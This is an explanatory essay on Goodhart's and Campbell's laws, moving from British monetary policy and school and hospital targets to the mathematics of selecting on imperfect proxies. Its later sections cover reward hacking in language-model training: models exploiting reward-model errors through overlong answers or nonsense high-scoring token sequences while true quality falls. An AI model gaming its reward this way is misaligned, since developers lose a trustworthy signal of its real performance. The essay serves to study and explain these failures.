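# Goodhart's law and Campbell's law: how optimising a proxy metric changes systems and the people who use them

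## What Goodhart and Campbell said, and how the two laws differ

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both date from the 1970s and describe what tends to go wrong when people use numbers to make decisions. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed that statistical relationships which had looked reliable stopped holding once central banks used them to make policy. Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, noticed that people come under pressure to corrupt an indicator when decisions depend on it, and that the schools, police forces and offices being measured suffer too. Goodhart described the loss of a tool for prediction, while Campbell also described damage to the activity itself. The two laws do overlap, and writers often treat them as one idea.

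Economists, education researchers, hospital managers and AI researchers all cite the laws now. The connection to AI is unusually direct because engineers train a deep learning model by adjusting it until some number, typically a measure of its errors, is as low as they can get it. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), deep learning is therefore by definition a process in which the measure is the target.

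### The basic terms

Suppose the managers of a hospital emergency department want nobody to wait inappropriately long for care. That is their goal, meaning what a person or organisation wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. It is hard to measure because an acceptable wait for a sprained wrist is dangerous for chest pain. The hospital can easily record the time between a patient's arrival and departure, and long stays and bad waits ordinarily go together. Length of stay is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal because the two have been correlated. If the health ministry judges hospitals by the share of patients who leave within six hours, that share is a metric, a proxy in the form of a number that people use to make decisions. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's emergency department target, distinguishes the metric from the goal, which is to prevent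 inappropriately long waits, not to give everyone a six-hour wait.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process selects or acts to raise the proxy. A ministry applies a little pressure if it mentions the six-hour figure in an annual report, and a lot if it dismisses managers over it. Under light pressure, a manager might open another treatment room, which improves the figure and helps patients. Under heavy pressure, staff might turn first to whoever has been there for five hours and fifty minutes, even if a sicker patient has just come in. The share keeps rising, but it becomes a less reliable sign of whether anyone waits dangerously long. A Goodhart effect is a weakening or reversal of the link between proxy and goal that is caused by optimising the proxy. A cruder way to raise the figure is metric manipulation, which is setting a metric's value directly without changing what it was meant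 to indicate, as when a clerk types in an earlier departure time.

In AI, reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. The true reward is the score that expresses the goal, and the proxy reward is the score the agent trains on. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of chat assistants often train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. Its predictions serve as the proxy reward. Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not intend.

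### The money equation that stopped working

Goodhart's remark came out of a failure at the Bank of England in which he had a personal stake. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes arriving at the Bank in 1968, when economists were arguing over whether the demand for money was predictable. The demand for money is the amount of cash and bank deposits that people and firms choose to hold, given their incomes, the price level and interest rates. The International Monetary Fund, which was lending to Britain after the devaluation of 1967, assumed that it was predictable. Its staff put forecasts of income and interest rates into a demand-for-money equation, calculated the amount of money consistent with the agreed plan, and set limits on credit accordingly. Many British economists distrusted this approach.

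So the Bank asked Goodhart to test it on British data. He and his colleague Andrew Crockett published their estimates in 1970 and found a fairly stable relationship, both for narrow money, M1, and for broad money, M3, which also includes deposits that earn interest. Equations of this family look roughly like this:

ln M* = a + b ln Y + ln P + c ln(1 + r)

Here M* is the money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on a competing asset such as a government bond. The coefficient c should be negative, since a better return elsewhere makes money less attractive. Actual holdings move towards M* gradually, closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each quarter. A later Bank estimate put that fraction at about 36 per cent for M3.

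If the equation was stable and c was negative, the Bank could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone, and it could drop the direct limits on bank lending that had been in force more or less continuously since 1939. The Bank used Goodhart's work as one of its arguments for dropping the limits. The Treasury feared a credit explosion but gave way, and in September 1971 a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished the lending ceilings along with the main banks' agreement to fix interest rates among themselves. As late as March 1972, L. D. D. Price wrote in the Bank's bulletin that equations of this type were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

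In the Bank's own check, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The test was fairly lenient, because each forecast started from the true money stock of the previous quarter, so errors could not accumulate. Even so, the M3 forecast was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them it missed by more than twice the equation's standard error. The error for companies' holdings of M3 exceeded 11 per cent in one quarter of 1973. The M1 equation performed much better, with only two significant misses. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent, M3 by about 75 per cent and companies' M3 by about 100 per cent.

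The likely cause was the reform itself. Before 1971 the main banks paid a standard rate on deposits, two percentage points below the Bank of England's own rate. Afterwards they bid against one another for large deposits and began to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank at interest. This gave companies a reason to hold M3 that had barely existed in the years used to estimate the equation. At times a large company could borrow from a bank at a lower rate than the money market paid on deposits, and some borrowed just to put the money back into the banking system. Every pound of this "round-tripping" added to M3 without anyone earning or spending more.

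Hacche also considered other explanations, such as an equation that had left out something important from the start, but thought a structural change fitted best. As one would expect after such a change, the forecasts were worse for aggregates with a larger share of the newly competitive deposits. Canada's money stock had also behaved similarly after the country removed similar restrictions in 1967. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit for the period after the reform, the equations fitted better. This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hacche had tried four versions of the new variable and kept the one that gave the best results, and even that one left part of the forecasting failure unexplained.

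### A joke that became a law

By 1975 money-demand equations had broken down in much of the developed world, not only in Britain. Goodhart noticed that, almost everywhere, the worst breakdown was in the equation for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He generalised this pattern into a law in *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

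Goodhart did not mean the line very seriously. In the memoir, he calls it a "jocular footnote" and finds it slightly odd that his public reputation should rest on it. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he described it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on no deeper analysis, only "some limited empirical observation".

The evidence is limited. The mid-1970s brought an oil shock, high inflation and a property boom and bust, which would have made any equation from the 1960s less accurate, and critics at the time blamed the British breakdown on lax monetary policy. Each central bank had also tended to pick the aggregate with the steadiest record so far, and anything picked for an unusually good record is likely to do less well afterwards, whether or not anyone puts pressure on it. This selection could explain why the chosen aggregates became as unreliable as the others, but it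 doesn't so easily explain why they became less reliable than the others.

In the British case, the equation failed because the Bank had relied on it to justify changing the conditions under which the equation had held, not because anyone was gaming M3. No bank or company had an M3 figure to hit, and the firms that moved their money into certificates of deposit did so for a better rate of interest.

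### What Strathern's paraphrase changed

Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper about the spread of audit in British universities. She was restating the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had published a very similar version the year before.

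Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, and it makes a different claim. In Goodhart's wording, a regularity (a relationship between two quantities) collapses. M3 in 1973 was still an accurate count of bank deposits and cash, but its relationship with national income had broken down. Strathern's wording puts the fault in the measure, which encourages people to look for bad data or cheating. They can then miss cases where the data are sound but the relationship has changed.

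Her wording also introduces a target, which implies people who know about it. This suited her subject, universities, where a researcher whose job depends on a count of publications has every reason to change how they publish. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, which compares the two wordings, explains the effect entirely as people changing their behaviour in response to the use of a measure, both those who set the target and those under it. That seems right for universities, but it is incomplete for Goodhart's own example, because the depositors of 1972 were not responding to M3 at all.

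Goodhart originally wrote that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, whereas in the paraphrase a measure "ceases" to be good. He dropped the hedge himself in his 1997 memoir, where the regularity "will collapse". The stronger form is hard to defend as a general rule. *Beyond Targets* reports that the same health care studies that found perverse effects of targets also recognised real improvements. How far and how fast a measure degrades depends on the pressure and on what people can do to raise the number.

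### Campbell's two laws

Campbell came to the subject because he wanted governments to run social programmes as experiments and measure the results properly, and corrupt indicators threatened that project. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) compares official statistics to votes. Once a number helps to decide who gets jobs, money or power, people will try to influence it. Campbell trusted Chicago's census figures more than its vote counts because, until shortly before he wrote, little had depended on the census.

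From this, Campbell drew what he called "pessimistic laws". "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first claim is about the indicator, and the second is about the processes it measures. He limited both to the United States, at least at first, and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously.

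The claim about the process does not follow from the claim about the indicator, though readers often confuse the two. If a clerk in the emergency department enters false departure times, the six-hour figure becomes worthless, but the doctors treat every patient exactly as they did before. This is a Goodhart effect without any damage to the process. If the clerk records the times accurately but the doctors discharge people early to meet the target, care gets worse even though every record is true. The figure also becomes a poorer guide to good care, so damage to the process tends to cause a Goodhart effect as well.

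The damage also happens only if the easiest way to raise the number is to change the work itself. Where nobody checks the records, faking them may be easier, and the work may be unaffected. Stricter auditing makes the records accurate, but it can also lead people to change the work instead. A reformer who thinks only about the indicator's accuracy could therefore make things worse.

Campbell illustrated his law with school testing. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". But when the scores become the purpose of the teaching, they stop showing how much pupils know, and the teaching gets worse. He reported the same corruption of both the measure and the work in police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved.

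So the laws differ in what is at stake. A central bank that loses a money-demand equation can look for another instrument, whereas a school that spends years drilling test items has lost some education. The laws also differ in form. Goodhart's regularity collapses "once" pressure is applied, which suggests an abrupt change, while Campbell's "the more … the more" means that corruption grows as more decisions depend on the number. Campbell's version is easier to test, at least in principle, because one can compare the same indicator under low and high stakes.

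### Priority, and the Lucas critique

Goodhart's name is better known, but whether he came first is disputed. His footnote dates from 1975 and Campbell's paper from December 1976, but Campbell wrote in his opening note that he had presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Jeffery Rodamar, in *There ought to be a law!* (2018), argued for Campbell's priority and traced versions of the idea back to 1969. *Building less-flawed metrics* also credits Campbell with the earlier discovery. In its account, Campbell was looking at participants who exploit metrics, while Goodhart was looking at inferences that break down when the rules change. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces the older, general worry to the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote in 1936 about the unintended consequences of deliberate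 action, and to Steven Kerr's management classic on rewarding one thing while hoping for another.

Economists usually connect Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas argued that economists cannot predict the effects of a new policy from relationships they estimated under an old one, because people change their behaviour in response to policy. This fits the British episode well, since banks' behaviour before 1971 was a poor guide to their behaviour under new rules. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart accepted that his law contains the core of the critique, and conceded that Lucas had a theory while he himself had only an observation. But he thought his law was somewhat broader, because it also covers the authorities. Officials who have announced a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation by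 others.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Later writers have tried to explain more systematically how the link between a proxy and a goal breaks down. AI researchers tend to use the classification that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguish four ways it can happen.

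- Regressional: choosing the highest values of an imperfect proxy also means choosing the largest errors. An employer who hires the top scorer on a test probably gets someone able who also had a lucky day, so the new recruit will tend to fall a little short of the score.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned from short towers will mislead someone who builds a very tall one.
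- Causal: the person in charge acts on the system, and the action itself changes the relationship. An engineer picks a site for its strong winds and then builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind down.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the choice of proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people began to breed cobras in order to collect it.

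The four often occur together but need different remedies. More accurate measurement shrinks the regressional effect, but it would not have stopped the cobra breeders. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, instead merges the two names and uses them only for one causal mistake, in which a decision-maker tries to influence something that is correlated with the goal but does not reliably cause it.

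Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, since neither of them set out the idea formally. They place Campbell's law nearest to the adversarial kind. That fits his claim about indicators, which people corrupt for their own ends, but it leaves out his claim about processes, because a definition based on a broken correlation does not cover the harm done to the patients or pupils. The British money equation is closest to the causal kind, because the Bank's own reform changed the relationship it was relying on. The fit is still loose, since the banks and companies that moved the money had their own aims, though none of them needed to deceive anybody.

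## How selecting on an imperfect measure fails

Choosing the option with the best score can turn out badly even if nobody cheats and the choice changes neither the measure nor the options, as when an employer hires the top scorer on a test. Two of the four Goodhart effects that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, the regressional and the extremal, need only this kind of selection. How bad the result can be depends on the errors in the score. In the mildest case, the recruit is good but less good than the score suggested. Using the test may also be no better than hiring at random, or the employer may end up with someone worse than a random applicant, in which case it would have been better not to use the test.

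### Noise alone

Let M be an applicant's test score and G the ability the employer cares about, and suppose that M = G + X, where X is a random error unrelated to G. Let G and X both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. When an applicant scores 4, ability and luck have on average contributed equally, so the expected ability is 2. More generally, for normal distributions with mean 0, the average goal among candidates who score m is

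m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

In practice the employer takes the best of whoever applies, with these average results:

| Candidates | Score of the top scorer (M) | Ability of the top scorer (G) | Ability of the ablest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between the top scorer's score and ability widens from 1.09 to 2.29, so an employer who took scores at face value would be more disappointed the more people applied. But the top scorer's ability still rises in every row, and the employer gets about 71 per cent of what a perfect test would deliver, whether 10 people apply or 1,000. Noise of this kind therefore justifies discounting the score but not selecting less strictly. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because any inexact metric will diverge from the goal at the top.

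The correlation between score and goal also fades among the top scorers, even when selecting on the score still works. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that for normal distributions this correlation shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises, while the average value of the goal among those selected keeps growing in proportion to the cut-off. They call this the benign case. The result holds even if goal and error are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error. An employer who finds that test scores barely predict the work of people already hired shouldn't conclude that the test was useless for choosing them.

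### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. When two heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, one was probably enormous and the other ordinary, whereas two normal quantities would probably both be fairly large. A test score is the sum of ability and error, so if the error is heavy-tailed and ability is not, the very highest scorers are probably people with average ability and very large errors.

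Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if a measure's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal among options scoring above a cut-off returns to the average for all options as the cut-off rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied an example where the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is small but follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Although the score correlates almost perfectly with the goal across all options, the average goal first rises as selection tightens, then drops sharply and returns to its level without selection. With an exponential error, which is on the border between light- and heavy-tailed, the average goal rises to a plateau.

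In the heavy-tailed case, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", the employer loses all the potential gain from selection, but the option selected is on average no worse than a random one.

As a cautious rule for errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. That means selecting at least the top 48 per cent when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any real metric could reach. The rule is often too strict, even for errors with thick tails. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the correlation turned negative only at about the top one in four million. When errors are independent and normally distributed,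 further selection never lowers the goal.

Under this simple additive model, selection can do harm only if the error depends on the goal. Suppose reckless fund managers have the worst long-run prospects and the widest spread of yearly results. The year's top performer is then likely to be a reckless manager who got lucky, and an investor who follows the rankings does worse than one who picks a fund at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a mathematical example in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so ordinary checks for bias would not reveal the problem. Yet as selection tightens, the average value of the goal among the selected options falls without limit.

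Majka and El-Mhamdi added an example that goes against the usual advice about tails. In their example, the goal is never negative and large errors occur mostly where it is close to zero, so hard selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a given large error is then stronger evidence of a low goal. Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues describe an unbiased score with normally distributed errors for middling options and no error for the rest. If the errors are wide enough, the top scores come almost entirely from middling options, and the goal stops rising. A decision-maker who knows how heavy the tail is therefore learns rather little from it without also knowing which options have the large errors.

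### A relationship that bends

Selection can also do harm with no noise at all. Suppose the goal depends on the metric exactly as

G = M − 0.1M²

and that everyone has only ever seen values of M between 0 and 1. Over that range the curve is nearly straight, and at M = 1 the goal is 0.9. An analyst who extended the line would expect a goal of 9 at M = 10. In fact the goal peaks at 2.5 when M = 5 and is back to zero at M = 10. At M = 12 it is −2.4, worse than at the start. Measuring M more accurately would not help, because M was never wrong. The analyst needs observations from further out.

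This is an extremal effect. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such effects into two groups. In the first, one relationship holds everywhere, but the available data were too few or too narrow to show its shape, as with this curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes past a certain point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so the link between measured wind and storm damage differs above that speed.

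El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a small case of the first kind. A program recommends items to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program has already shown. The designers choose among 100,000 candidate programs with a simulator that gets the user's real preference right but underestimates the drift. Simulated and actual satisfaction were strongly correlated across the candidates, at 0.8. The program that scored best in the simulator achieved an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best candidate achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the numbers in this toy example, but it shows that the top-scoring option can be far worse than the best one even when the overall correlation is strong.

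### Overoptimising a reward model

AI developers face the same problem when they optimise a language model against a reward model, which has learned from a limited set of examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the first careful measurements of the problem. Having people judge every output would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then used each smaller model as a proxy, optimising a language model against it and tracking how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

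Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are two ways to optimise a language model's answers against a proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the one that scores highest on the proxy is kept, much as an employer chooses among n applicants. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself.

To put both on one scale, the researchers measured how far the new policy π had moved from the starting policy π₀ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

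KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y. KL, measured in nats, is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy more often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With d as the square root of KL, two formulas described the gain R in gold score:

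- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. The best-of-n formula has the same form as M − 0.1M². It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and they note that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

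Larger proxies gave the gold score a higher peak and a slower decline. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, and almost all of the benefit came from a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

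Independent normal noise cannot explain these curves, because the gold score would then have kept rising indefinitely. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the decline mainly to extremal effects. If longer answers are usually better in the training examples, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation will produce answers far longer than any in the examples. They had seen models give very long answers where a short one was preferable. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The gold model was also a stand-in for people, so the curves don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

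### What later work confirmed and corrected

The same rise and fall occurs with direct alignment methods, which train the language model on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula.

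The pattern also occurs when the proxy is not trained on preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rewarded models according to rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain, and then tested them on different questions. In the medical experiment, the test score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. In the science experiment, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

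The true reward does not always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overstates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n sampling still picks the best one. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation would pick. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible patterns as n grows: the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

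Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem, too strong as stated, that the true reward has at most one turning point as the number of answers sampled grows. Suppose answers are good if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01 per cent, and bad otherwise. A single random answer is then good 45 per cent of the time, the best of 5 about 74 per cent, the best of 100 less than 2 per cent, and the best of 100,000 nearly always. The true reward rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if average quality, plotted against the proxy score, turns only once, which may well be usual. Where it holds, a developer can collect true scores for one sample of answers and use them to calculate how many answers it is best to select from. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with small reward models trained on preferences, some of them corrupted with 25 per cent label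 noise. The method found the peak where there was one. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

Gao's experiment left open how the size of the preference data limits the gain, since the coefficients did not vary cleanly with it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If a developer has C comparisons and allows the policy to move by at most K nats, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

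σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pC) } )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is close to that for the job applicants. C comparisons involve at most 2C answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. The best of 2C normal draws lies only about √(2 log 2C) standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect use of the data cannot do better. The K in the formula limits the gain in the same way, because sampling n answers costs about log n nats. For a developer, it follows that the permitted distance should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A shorter distance wastes data, and a longer one mostly exploits the proxy's mistakes.

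They tested the prediction in an updated version of Gao's set-up. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the square root is less certain than the conclusion that returns to data diminish very fast. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 raised the square root of their logarithm by only about 40 per cent. The experiment again used a model in place of people, and it reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training a new one.

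### Penalties for moving too far

Since a proxy is most reliable near the examples it learned from, developers commonly penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Instead of maximising the proxy reward alone, the training maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL

The developer chooses β, which is unrelated to the coefficient in Gao's curves. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(proxy reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A large β keeps the model close to its starting probabilities, while a smaller β lets it move further from them to get a higher proxy reward.

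Kwa and colleagues showed that the true reward grows without bound as the developer relaxes the KL penalty, provided that error and goal are independent, both have light tails and the goal has no upper limit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the gold score at a given KL was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty acted much like stopping the training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

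When proxy rewards have heavy tails, the KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose the chance that an answer's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³, and the average reward is near zero. A policy could behave almost as before but produce answers with rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred, instead of one time in a billion. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. Producing rewards above a million one time in 100,000 gives at least the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Even rarer answers with even higher rewards can give the same increase with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the proxy rewards followed a normal distribution with variance 1, an increase of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

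KL divergence fails here because it averages over everything the policy does, so a change that affects one answer in 100,000 barely changes it. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the proxy reward rises sharply while true quality stays the same. Kwa and colleagues proved that policies with very high proxy reward and little KL divergence exist whenever the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, but they did not prove that training would find them.

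Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of any. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, or even lighter-tailed at the top. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but found only modestly high-scoring ones that the chat model was extremely unlikely to write. Using the best of them one time in a hundred would have required a divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, unless OpenAI's reward models differed from the open ones. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that whatever makes an answer score too high also tends to make it bad.

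Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-n sampling would pick the same ones. But reinforcement learning responds to the size of the scores, and under a KL penalty the score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed. In a second experiment, heavy tails arose without altering the scores. The researchers trained a model to find token sequences, often nonsense, that a reward model scored far too highly, and under the KL penalty its rewards became heavy-tailed as it learned. Light tails on ordinary text are therefore weak evidence that rewards will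 stay light-tailed when a model is optimised to find high-scoring outputs.

They propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure of distance that gives much more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. Making a one-in-a-billion answer ten million times more likely then incurs a large penalty, even if the answer remains rare. In both experiments, the researchers also scored the answers with a separate reward model not used in training. That score rose and then fell under KL, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as before. Neither method corrects the proxy, though. Best-of-n still loses its gain if n is large enough and the errors are heavy-tailed, and a Rényi penalty limits how far the proxy reward can rise without showing whether the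 true reward has already begun to fall.

Even a very small KL distance does not prove that optimisation is safe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, the model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL never exceeded 0.01, though training software often reports KL as an average per token, so the distance over a whole answer may have been much larger. The sample of 84 questions is small, but on a larger set of 320, the model by the end of training got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

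## How an AI learner comes to act on the indicator instead of its cause

An employer who hires the top scorer on a test uses the scores as they are. Many decision-makers can also change the measure they rely on, and then even an accurate measure can mislead them. For example, a high barometer reading is a good sign of a dry afternoon, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't change the weather.

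Acting on an indicator instead of its cause is a causal Goodhart effect. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's early essay on the four kinds of Goodhart effect, gives a simple way to recognise it. The problem goes away if the decision-maker looks for a case where the proxy happens to be high, instead of making it high. In the essay's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Garrabrant could not think of a good example from AI, and expected AI systems to avoid such errors easily. Ashton later built a very small problem in which a standard learning algorithm made this error in every run.

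### A dog, a barometer and a button

An imaginary dog in Scotland has to decide whether to wear its coat on a walk. The choice depends on the weather during the walk, which the dog cannot see yet. It can see the current weather and a barometer. At each time step the air pressure is either high or low, and the dog cannot observe it directly. The barometer shows the current pressure correctly 90 per cent of the time. The weather at the next step also follows the current pressure 90 per cent of the time, with sun after high pressure and rain after low. The barometer has a button that makes it read high at the next step, whatever the pressure is.

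The dog can wait, press the button, leave with its coat or leave without it. Waiting and pressing each cost 1 point. Leaving ends the episode and earns these rewards:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

In the first experiment the pressure has no autocorrelation (each step is a fresh coin toss), so one can calculate the value of each strategy by hand. After an honest high reading, sun follows if the barometer and the weather both behave as usual (0.9 × 0.9) or both do the opposite (0.1 × 0.1), so its probability is 0.82. Leaving without a coat then earns 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. After an honest low reading, rain has a probability of 0.82, and leaving with a coat earns 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84 on average.

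So the dog should leave without its coat when the barometer reads high. The strategies differ in what it does when the barometer reads low:

| Response to a low reading | Average reward from that point | Average reward over all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a high reading | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| Leave with the coat | 1.84 | 3.48 |
| Press the button, then leave without the coat | −1 | 2.06 |

Waiting is worth 4.12 points because half of all readings are high, so the dog waits one step on average and then collects 5.12. Pressing is much worse because the dog loses 1 point, a new coin toss sets the pressure, and the dog walks out without a coat into sun or rain with equal probability, which earns nothing on average.

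Waiting and pressing the button take the same effort, and neither changes the weather. If the dog waits, it sees an accurate reading at the next step, but if it presses, the reading is always high, so the dog loses information and does worse as a result.

### Seeing a high reading and setting one

Researchers who study causation use separate notation for observing a reading and setting it. The probability of sun given that the barometer reads high, P(sun | high), is 0.82, while the probability of sun given that somebody has set it to high, P(sun | do(high)), is 0.5. An observer can infer the pressure from a reading that nobody has set, and then infer the weather from the pressure. When somebody sets the reading by pressing the button, it no longer depends on the pressure, so it provides no evidence about the weather.

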